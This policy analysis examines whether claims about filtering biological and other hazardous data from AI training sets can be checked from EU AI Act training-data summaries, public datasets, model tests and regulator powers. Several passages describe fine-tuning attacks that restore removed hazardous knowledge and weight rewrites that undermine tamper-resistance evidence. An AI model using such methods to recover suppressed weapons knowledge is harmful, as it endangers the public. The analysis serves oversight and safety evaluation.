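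A summary that doesn't mention hazardous-data filtering also doesn't contradict a developer's claim elsewhere to have done it. If OpenAI published a summary for gpt-oss with only a sentence on illegal content, its claim about biosecurity filtering would be as credible as it is now and would still rest on OpenAI's word.

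## What an outsider can check from a summary

A reader can almost never confirm or refute a claim about hazard filtering using the summary alone, because a typical filter removes too little text to change a provider's answers on size, datasets or websites. Readers can check far more when a developer also publishes its training data and filter code, but they still can't prove that nothing dangerous remains.

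### Size bands

Suppose a provider has 15 trillion tokens of text and filters out 10% of them. It trains on the remaining 13.5 trillion and ticks the top band (more than 10 trillion tokens), as it would have without the filter. It would have to remove at least 5 trillion tokens, a third of the text, to move down a band. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents at either stage of training.

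Ordinary quality filters often remove that much. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens that they built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Hugging Face, which publishes it, also offers two versions limited to educational pages, with 5.4 trillion and 1.3 trillion tokens. A provider that switched from the full dataset to the 5.4-trillion version would discard 64% of the text and move down a band. This drop would not be evidence of hazard filtering, because a clearly written virology paper could easily count as educational.

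A hazard filter could change the reported band if the dataset was just above a boundary before filtering. For example, removing 5% of 10.5 trillion tokens leaves just under 10 trillion. But readers see only the final band, so they could not tell that filtering had changed it.

The bands are so wide that very different models fall in the same one. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the answers for 11 models in July 2026. Six were in the top band for text and five in the middle one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro shared the top band with SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a provider at the upper end could remove 99.9% of its text and still be in the same band.

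Even exact figures would not reveal a filter if the provider replaced the data it removed. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, would have had to report 550 billion tokens for both their filtered and unfiltered models.

### Named datasets

A provider has to name a public text dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the total size of the provider's public text datasets. If they total 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is 300 billion. Biomedical collections can be far smaller than that. O'Brien and colleagues defined hazardous biology using 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Two passes over those papers amount to about 305 million tokens, so the collection contains roughly 150 million. The threshold is about 2,000 times as high.

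General science collections can also fall below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues took 11.45 billion tokens from peS2o, a collection of academic papers, which would be 0.11% of 10 trillion tokens. A provider would have to name a dataset of this size only if all the provider's public text totalled less than about 380 billion tokens, which is very little for a modern language model.

If O'Brien and colleagues filled in the template for their own models, they would not have to name peS2o, because it made up only 2.1% of all the text they used. Its share was 22.9% in the annealing stage, where they concentrated the scientific material. If all their datasets count as public, they would have to name only DCLM, a collection of web pages. A reader could not tell from the list of large datasets that the models had been trained on millions of academic documents.

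The absence of a biomedical collection from the list is not evidence that a provider avoided or removed such material. A named dataset is more useful because a reader may be able to download it and see what the provider started with, but only if the provider also gives the version. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version.

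### Lists of websites

A domain list shows which sites a provider used but not which pages, so an archive's entry stays the same when a filter removes its hazardous papers. A site may be missing because the provider blocked it as hazardous, respected the owner's opt-out, scraped too little from it to list it, or never visited it. The provider could also have obtained the site's pages through Common Crawl, which belongs under public datasets and does not count towards the list of scraped domains, so a model could have learned from thousands of papers on a site that its summary doesn't name.

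If a developer claims to have used nothing from a particular site but the site is on its list, either the claim or the list is wrong. But the large providers compared earlier describe types of site instead of listing domains, and Google does the same for Gemma 4.

The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected works from a specific domain that is not on the list, so a virology journal could ask about its own website. The provider does not have to answer, and a "yes" would not reveal which of the journal's papers the provider had filtered out.

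### When the training data is public

Readers can get past these limits for a few open models, such as Apertus v1.5 from the Swiss National AI Institute. The institute's summary links to its large datasets, a complete list of its pre-training datasets, and code for preparing them. In July 2026, the text-processing code for version 1.5 was still "soon to come", but the code for version 1 was available. The institute says it used the same filtering methods for the datasets that both versions share, and very similar ones for the rest.

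SmolLM3 is another candidate. According to Maynard, Hugging Face reported training it only on public and synthetic data, with no licensed, private, scraped or user data.

To check a filter on a model like these, a reader would go through five steps:

1. Obtain the data. The reader needs the exact version of each dataset, both before and after filtering. If the developer published only the filtered version, the original public dataset can serve as the "before" copy.
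2. Rerun the filter. The reader applies the developer's code, classifier and threshold to the original data and compares the result with the published version. A match shows that the published data went through the filter that the developer described.
3. Sample the remaining documents. Specialists read documents drawn at random from the filtered data and count the hazardous ones.
4. Sample the removed documents. The reader needs this count as well to work out what share of the hazardous material the filter missed.
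5. Search for specific material. Random sampling is poor at finding rare documents, so the reader also looks directly for known hazardous papers and subjects.

The second step can be done on a random portion of the dataset, which would be enough to show whether the developer's description was accurate. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips to filter their 550 billion tokens. Apertus v1.5 has about 31 times as much text, so running a similar filter on all of it could take more than six weeks on the same chips.

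For Apertus, a reader could check the institute's claim about filtering toxic text. The institute doesn't claim to filter weapons-related material, but because the data is public, a researcher could still run the *Deep Ignorance* filter over it and estimate how much hazardous biology it contains.

The Apertus form is marked "Yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but gives no details. But Maynard recorded "No" on both questions for the earlier Apertus-70B. A reader would have to ask the institute whether the published datasets are complete.

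The reader also has to trust that the developer trained the model on the data it published. Retraining the model would be a strong test, but it would take a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 chip-hours to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so retraining the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model would take about 300 times as much if it was trained on all 17 trillion tokens.

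Publishing everything can also be risky, because anyone who has a dataset from both before and after filtering can compare the two to find the documents the developer considered most dangerous. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* kept both its filtered and its withheld data private to reduce such hazards. A compromise is to share the sensitive part with approved researchers, as the WMDP test does with its collection of biology papers.

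### What a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of the documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* documents is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which is therefore the upper limit on the hazardous share at 95% confidence. If specialists read 3,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous, the hazardous share is probably below 0.1%.

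That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the size of the dataset. In 10 billion documents, 0.1% is 10 million.

| Random documents read, none hazardous | Highest share still plausible | Hazardous documents still possible in 10 billion | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 million | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 million | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 5,000 hours |
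| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 50,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person nearly 30 years full-time. The calculation also assumes that the specialists recognise every hazardous document they read. If they recognise only 80%, the first limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

A clean sample may not be evidence that the developer used a filter. Suppose a dataset of 10 billion documents contains all 24,453 of the hazardous biology papers from *Deep Ignorance* and nothing else of concern. A random sample of 3,000 documents would have a 0.7% chance of including at least one of them. The reader would almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the developer had removed the papers.

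Random samples work much better for checking a broad filter. The loosest filter that O'Brien and colleagues describe removed 0.94% of the pre-training documents, so a random sample of 3,000 unfiltered documents should contain about 28 that it would remove. If a reader runs the same filter on 3,000 documents sampled from a developer's published data and it flags none, the developer has almost certainly removed such documents or started from very different text.

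### Estimating the miss rate

The share of hazardous documents left in a dataset is not the same as the filter's miss rate, which is the share of all hazardous documents that it failed to catch. Suppose a developer filters 1 billion documents and removes 10 million. Specialists read 1,000 of the removed documents and judge 300 of them hazardous, so the filter caught about 3 million. They also read 3,000 of the 990 million that remain and find three hazardous ones. That is 0.1%, so the filter missed about 990,000:

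0.99 million ÷ (3 million + 0.99 million) ≈ 25%

The filter missed an estimated quarter of what it was meant to remove, even though the data looks 99.9% clean. The estimate is very rough because it depends on three documents. Its 95% range is about 6% to 49%, even if the count of caught documents is exact.

### Why the reader also needs a targeted search

Specialists can learn more from reading the same number of documents if they sample where hazardous text is most likely to be. Suppose that 800 million of the 10 billion remaining documents contain at least two terms from a blocklist. If specialists read a sample of 3,000 of these and find nothing hazardous, that group probably contains fewer than 800,000 hazardous documents. If they had instead sampled 3,000 from all 10 billion and found nothing, there could still be as many as 10 million.

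This method depends on what the blocklist covers. *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist built from English scientific papers, but the Apertus text covers more than 1,000 languages. An English blocklist would miss much of the same material in Russian or Chinese. Hazardous information can also appear in other forms. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles so that its classifier would learn to recognise hazardous content in those forms.

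A targeted search should cover translations, lecture notes and copies of known papers, as well as documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold. One hazardous paper left in the training data is enough to refute a claim that the developer removed all of them, but the reader also needs random samples to estimate how many others the filter missed.

### *Deep Ignorance* as a checkable claim

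*Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives an example of a checkable claim. O'Brien and colleagues provide all six facts on the checklist and have released their code, training data and a set of models with different filters. An outsider can repeat their tests and needs permission only for access to the WMDP papers.

The models differ in whether the researchers used the blocklist alone or also used the classifier to return some blocked documents to the dataset. This table compares four of the models. Guessing would score 25% in both hazard columns.

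| Filter in pre-training | Filter in annealing | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, without seeing the choices | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

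All the filters greatly reduced hazardous knowledge and did little damage elsewhere. The general score, an average of four tests, rose in two of the filtered models mainly because of one reading comprehension test, so the rise may be due to chance. On MMLU, a broad exam that includes some biology, the strictest filter lowered the score from 44.9% to 43.2%.

The filter's measured effect differs greatly between the two hazard columns. With the blocklist in both stages, the model lost about 42% of its lead over guessing on multiple-choice questions. It lost the whole lead on the other test, in which the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer without showing it the alternatives. A developer could truthfully quote either result, so a reader who sees a percentage also needs to know the type of test.

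Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original WMDP biology test, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models could answer 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the researchers removed those questions. They also gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points and the gap between them hardly changed, which suggests that the filtered model did have less knowledge.

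The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the hazardous papers, but that attack took only about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. The need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker, but the expense of good data might, since the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Still, the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting dangerous data relates to how much a model learns from it.

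In a test with 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, filtering did not help when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers point out that a person with access to such a source could read it without the model, so the model might add little. This argument is less reassuring when the model can explain a difficult paper to a beginner.

### Later studies of the same effect

Researchers have since tested filtering on other subjects and questioned part of the original result. Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text and compared the resulting models with one treated with a leading unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, attackers needed 13 times as much text to undo the removal of individual tokens as to undo the unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much to undo the removal of whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used.

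This supports the claim that filtering lasts longer than unlearning, but the advantage is much smaller than the tenfold one in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different subjects, models and attacks, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size, which is encouraging.

The result for protein models is less encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that filtering can be reversed with relatively few resources, and calls for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

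*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) is a more direct challenge because its experiments use the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. The researchers rewrote some weights in the models' attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, without changing the models' outputs. This took one pass over those weights and no extra training. Afterwards, the unfiltered model could be slower to relearn the hazardous material than the filtered one.

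How models rank in a relearning test can therefore depend on how their weights happen to be arranged, as well as on what the developer removed. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own runs, which had 293 training steps, about 3% as many as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Their result doesn't cast doubt on the finding that filtered models start out with less knowledge. But a developer can no longer cite slow relearning as proof that it filtered the data, since the developer could make an unfiltered model relearn just as slowly.

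### What testing the model adds

A reader without access to the training data can still test the model by asking it questions. If the model explains hazardous laboratory methods accurately and in detail, without a search tool or a document in the prompt, its developer can't truthfully say that the model lacks that knowledge. The developer may still have filtered the training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, scored 34% to 37% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, well above guessing.

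Poor answers are harder to interpret. The developer might have filtered the data, but there are several other explanations:

- The model knows the material and has learned to refuse such questions.
- The developer suppressed the knowledge after training.
- The model is too small, or had too little training, to answer difficult questions on any subject.
- The training data never contained much biology, so there was little to filter out.

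O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, to a model trained on unfiltered data. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, it then scored lower than the models trained on filtered data. A reader who judged by the scores alone would have mistaken it for a filtered model.

Someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it on harmless text to tell whether hazardous knowledge is missing or only suppressed. When the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the hazardous knowledge returned, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The test doesn't show why knowledge is missing, because a model trained only on legal documents would pass it without any filtering.

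To show that the filter caused the model's ignorance, a reader needs a second model that differs only in being trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues published one, and Anthropic trained such pairs for its experiment. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial model unless the developer provides the unfiltered version. They also can't do the fine-tuning test on a model that runs only on the developer's servers, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

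### Which claims a reader can settle

The last column assumes that the developer trained the model on the data it published.

| Developer's claim | With the summary alone | With public data and filter code |
|---|---|---|
| "We filtered our data for biological hazards" | Neither confirmed nor refuted | Confirmed or refuted by rerunning the filter |
| "We removed 5% of our documents" | Neither | Confirmed or refuted by comparing the data before and after filtering |
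| "We used nothing from this website" | Refuted if the site is on the domain list; otherwise neither | Confirmed or refuted if the data includes web addresses |
| "Our filter misses 5% of hazardous documents" | Neither | Refuted if the miss rate in large samples is clearly different; small samples usually settle nothing |
| "No hazardous documents remain" | Neither | Refuted by a single find; never confirmed by sampling |
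| "Our model lacks this knowledge" | Neither | Neither from the data; tests of the model can refute it |
| "Our model lacks this knowledge because we filtered the data" | Neither | Neither, unless the reader can also compare the model with an unfiltered twin |

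## What the AI Office can demand and how the template could change

The AI Office can find out far more about a filter than the public can, because it can demand documents and test the model. But it can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require providers to filter lawful hazardous data or to mention such filtering in the summary. A revised template could make more of this information public, though a compulsory question about hazard filters would fit poorly with the summary's legal purpose.

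### Documents, tests, orders and fines

The Act gives most of the formal powers to the European Commission, which supervises providers through the AI Office. Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

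*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access evaluators can get, which can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't record what the evaluators try. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings*.

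With this access, the AI Office could run tests on commercial models that outsiders can't, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether hazardous knowledge is missing or only suppressed. To learn whether a filter caused its absence, the Office would also need samples of the training data or a second model trained on unfiltered data. The Commission's list of possible access does not mention training data. The list is open-ended, but a provider could object that Article 92 covers access to a model and not to its training data. The Commission could also ask for samples under Article 91.

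Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then tell a provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Article 53, which includes the duty to publish a summary. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

*Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, ignored a request for information, gave misleading answers, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested.

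Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to act. For a continuing breach, such as a missing summary, the five years begin when the breach ends.

### A correct form and a working filter

The AI Office can ask whether a provider has filled in the summary properly and whether a filter the provider mentions exists and works. A properly completed summary doesn't show that the filter works. For example, if a provider writes in Section 3.2 that it removes terrorist content with classifiers, the answer is correct even if the classifiers miss half of that content, because the template sets no minimum performance.

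If the provider has no classifiers, the answer is false. The European Commission expects providers to report accurately and in good faith, so the AI Office could reasonably demand evidence that the classifiers exist. It would have less reason to ask how well they work, unless the provider had published figures.

In the Explanatory Notice, the Commission also says that the AI Office will supervise the duty "without performing a work-by-work assessment" or checking whether a provider used specific content. A novelist therefore can't expect the AI Office to search a dataset for her book, and a biosecurity researcher can't expect it to search for a particular virology paper. This limit applies only to supervision of the summary, so it doesn't prevent the AI Office from testing a model with systemic risk for weapons knowledge or asking how the provider reduced that risk.

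What the AI Office can demand therefore depends largely on where the developer describes its filter. The table gives the most natural reading of the Act, but no court appears to have tested that reading.

| Where the provider describes its filter | Can the AI Office ask whether it exists? | Can it ask how well it works? |
|---|---|---|
| In the summary | Yes, to check that the summary is accurate | Probably only if the summary gives figures |
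| In the technical documentation for authorities | Yes | To a limited extent |
| In a safety report on a model with systemic risk | Yes | Yes, if the provider relies on the filter to reduce the risk |
| Only in a public model card | Only if another duty makes the filter relevant | Only if another duty makes the filter relevant |

OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss seems to belong in the last row. The Commission could require OpenAI to publish the missing summary, but could not require the company to mention its CBRN filters there.

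A provider that repeated such a claim in Section 3.3, which is optional, would have to defend it to a regulator that can impose fines. That would make the claim more credible, but it would also give the provider's lawyers more reason to advise leaving the section blank.

### What stays confidential

In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission generally may not disclose the business secrets it has obtained. It can reject a company's claim that something is secret, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, but the company gets a week to object. The company under investigation can see the documents the Commission cites against it, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence. The implementing regulation gives researchers, journalists and rival companies no such access.

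If the AI Office examined a hazard filter and found that it missed half of its targets, the public might therefore learn nothing. If the AI Office takes no visible action against a provider, that is not evidence that the provider's filter works.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's first formal requests, in August 2026, dealt with copyright and safety separately. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August) reports that the Commission asked over 30 AI companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

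Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Virkkunen mentioned protection against model theft, access for external evaluators, responses to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Euractiv mentions no questions about filtering training data.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them, and no provider appears to have published its answers to the Commission. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then possibly a fine.

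Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to be prepared. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work to the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab still described the investigation into summaries as under way. By then, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or formal decision over a summary, or to have revised the template.

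The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, did not change the duty to publish a summary. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an overview on an independent information site, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes.

### Who can complain

Anyone who doubts a summary can start by writing to the provider, but the provider doesn't have to answer a member of the public. The form on OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* page accepts requests for model documentation and complaints about the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice. It has no option for complaints about safety filtering.

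Only downstream providers, which build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right to complain to the Commission about a summary. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks them to explain why they qualify and to send evidence where possible. They can't complain anonymously. *Article 89* also requires them to describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and give reasons for alleging a breach.

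The European Commission's general complaint form, the *AI Act Complaint Tool*, does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55. Its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* covers general-purpose models and is for people with a professional connection to a provider, who can report violations anonymously in any EU language.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. It can also issue a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. Outsiders can't issue these alerts, but they can try to interest the panel's members in their evidence.

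| Route | Who can use it | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to the provider | Anyone | No guaranteed answer |
| Complaint under Article 89 | Downstream providers | The Commission examines the complaint |
| General complaint tool | Anyone, but not about summaries | Nothing on this subject |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Anonymity and a secure inbox for follow-up questions |
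| Evidence sent informally to the AI Office | Anyone | No right to a decision |
| Evidence sent to the scientific panel | Anyone, informally | The panel decides whether to act |

Sharing findings informally with the AI Office can still be worthwhile, because the office can monitor providers without waiting for a complaint. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab are doing this, although they have no formal standing.

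A complaint is most likely to succeed if it concerns something the template requires. A company that builds medical software on a model could complain that the provider names Common Crawl but doesn't explain how it selected pages from it, which Section 2.1 requires if the provider used only part of Common Crawl. A complaint that the summary doesn't mention biological weapons would probably fail. The most useful evidence about a hazard filter could come from an employee, such as an engineer who knows that the company has switched off a filter it still describes in its safety reports.

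### Proposals to revise the template

The Commission can change the template without new legislation, and in the Explanatory Notice it promises to review it where necessary in the light of experience. Blankvoort and colleagues make six recommendations to the AI Office:

- Add structured questions about the document itself, such as its version and publication date.
- Show at the top whether the model is new or modified, and link to the original model's summary or explain why there is none.
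- Attach a guide to the information expected in each field.
- Test the fields with the people who are supposed to use them.
- Connect some fields to other laws, for example by adding data protection details to the section on user data.
- Create a central portal for all summaries, with an online form for completing them.

None of these concerns hazardous data, but some would help a reader who is looking for information about it. A guide could make clear whether providers must mention hazard filters when they explain how they selected parts of a large dataset. Tests with safety researchers would quickly show that the form lacks the information they need.

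The think tank Open Future wants precise figures for the size, composition and provenance of the data instead of broad ranges. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the Commission adopted much of the framework Open Future had proposed but reduced the detail. In its criticism of the final template, Open Future does not ask for a field on hazardous data either. The closest proposal is still the question about harmful content in the 2024 blueprint by Warso, Gahntz and Keller.

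Two recent essays make a broader case for disclosing such decisions. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that listing what is in a dataset will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Companies would have to reveal these choices but would remain free to make them. Similarly, a field on hazard filtering could ask providers what they did without requiring them to filter.

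### What a field on hazardous data could ask

A short field could cover most of the six-part checklist without asking for the filter itself:

1. Which chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards did you filter for, if any, and did you remove lawful scientific papers?
2. Which training stages did you filter?
3. What share of the data did you remove at each stage: less than 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 5%, or more than 5%?
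4. What shares of hazardous and harmless documents did the filter miss or wrongly remove, and how did you measure this?
5. How did the filter change the model's test results, and what would guessing have scored?

Providers could answer "none" or "not measured". The bands for the amount removed are wide, but they would separate the strictest pre-training filter in *Deep Ignorance* from the loosest. The field leaves out the classifier's threshold because readers couldn't compare thresholds between developers.

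#### Trade secrets

The proposed field doesn't require providers to disclose their exact curation methods, which the Commission promised to keep confidential. A competitor who learned that a company removed between 1% and 5% of its documents could not rebuild the classifier or obtain the dataset. Companies may still find it embarrassing to publish a high miss rate, but doing so would not reveal a trade secret.

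Open Future argues that properly completed summaries would reveal no meaningful competitive secrets, since the main developers all train on roughly the same public data. This argument is less convincing for filters, because developers may well clean similar sources in different ways. The field therefore has to be justified by how little detail it requires.

A more practical concern is cost, since a small company might not be able to pay specialists to label thousands of documents. It could avoid the expense by choosing "not measured", and readers would then know that nobody had checked the filter.

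#### The purpose of the summary

Recital 107 is a more serious obstacle because it ties the summary to people's rights under Union law and does not call for technical details such as error rates. A provider could also argue that Article 53(1)(d) covers content "used for training", but a filter removes content before training.

A compulsory field would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule of requiring specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. Supporters of the field could answer that the Notice mentions research into risks and harms, and that Section 3.2 already covers removed content, although that section is limited to illegal content.

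An optional field would avoid most of this difficulty, because the Commission already invites providers to disclose more than the minimum. It could also make a provider's silence more informative than it is now. Suppose that 70% of providers with a hazard filter reported it in the field, and that no provider without a filter claimed to have one. A reader who had put the chance of a filter at 50% would lower it to 23% on finding the field blank.

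Compulsory questions would fit better in the confidential reports on models with systemic risk, where companies already have to explain how they reduce CBRN risks. This would give the figures to the AI Office but not to the public.

#### The risk of misuse

A detailed account of a filter does not belong in a public document, because it could help someone who wants to cause harm. That person could use a blocklist as a set of search terms and a list of removed papers as a guide to the most dangerous literature. Error rates broken down by pathogen could show which knowledge remained in the model.

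Disclosing broad categories and overall figures carries much less risk. If a provider says that it filtered for biological but not chemical hazards, someone who wants to make a poison might choose its model over another. But that person could learn much the same by asking both models a few questions, and the provider can still use refusal training and other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues have already published far more than the template field would require. The risk deserves more care with open-weight models, whose providers can't rely on such safeguards.

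#### An independent auditor

Published figures can also mislead. The provider decides what counts as hazardous and which documents to test, and a narrow definition makes a low miss rate easy to achieve. The test documents may also differ from the real data, as Chen and colleagues suspected theirs did. An independent auditor could check the provider's figures against the training data and publish only the conclusions.

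The auditor could make the work manageable by using keywords to choose which documents to read. In the earlier example, the miss rate could have been from 6% to 49% because specialists found only three hazardous documents in the remaining data. Finding about 100 would narrow the range to roughly 21% to 29%. With random sampling, specialists would have to read around 100,000 documents to find that many, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at one minute each. If the auditor's own keyword list picked out 8% of the documents, including nearly all of the hazardous ones, they would need to read only about 8,000, which would take one specialist about 133 hours.

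The Commission's rules for appointing independent experts cover only evaluations under Article 92. The Commission checks the experts for conflicts of interest, including any contract with the provider in the previous 12 months, and they must keep what they see confidential. The Commission has no general power to send an auditor to confirm every summary. A provider could hire an auditor itself and publish the result in Section 3.3, but it would be paying the person who checks its claims and could choose not to publish a bad result.
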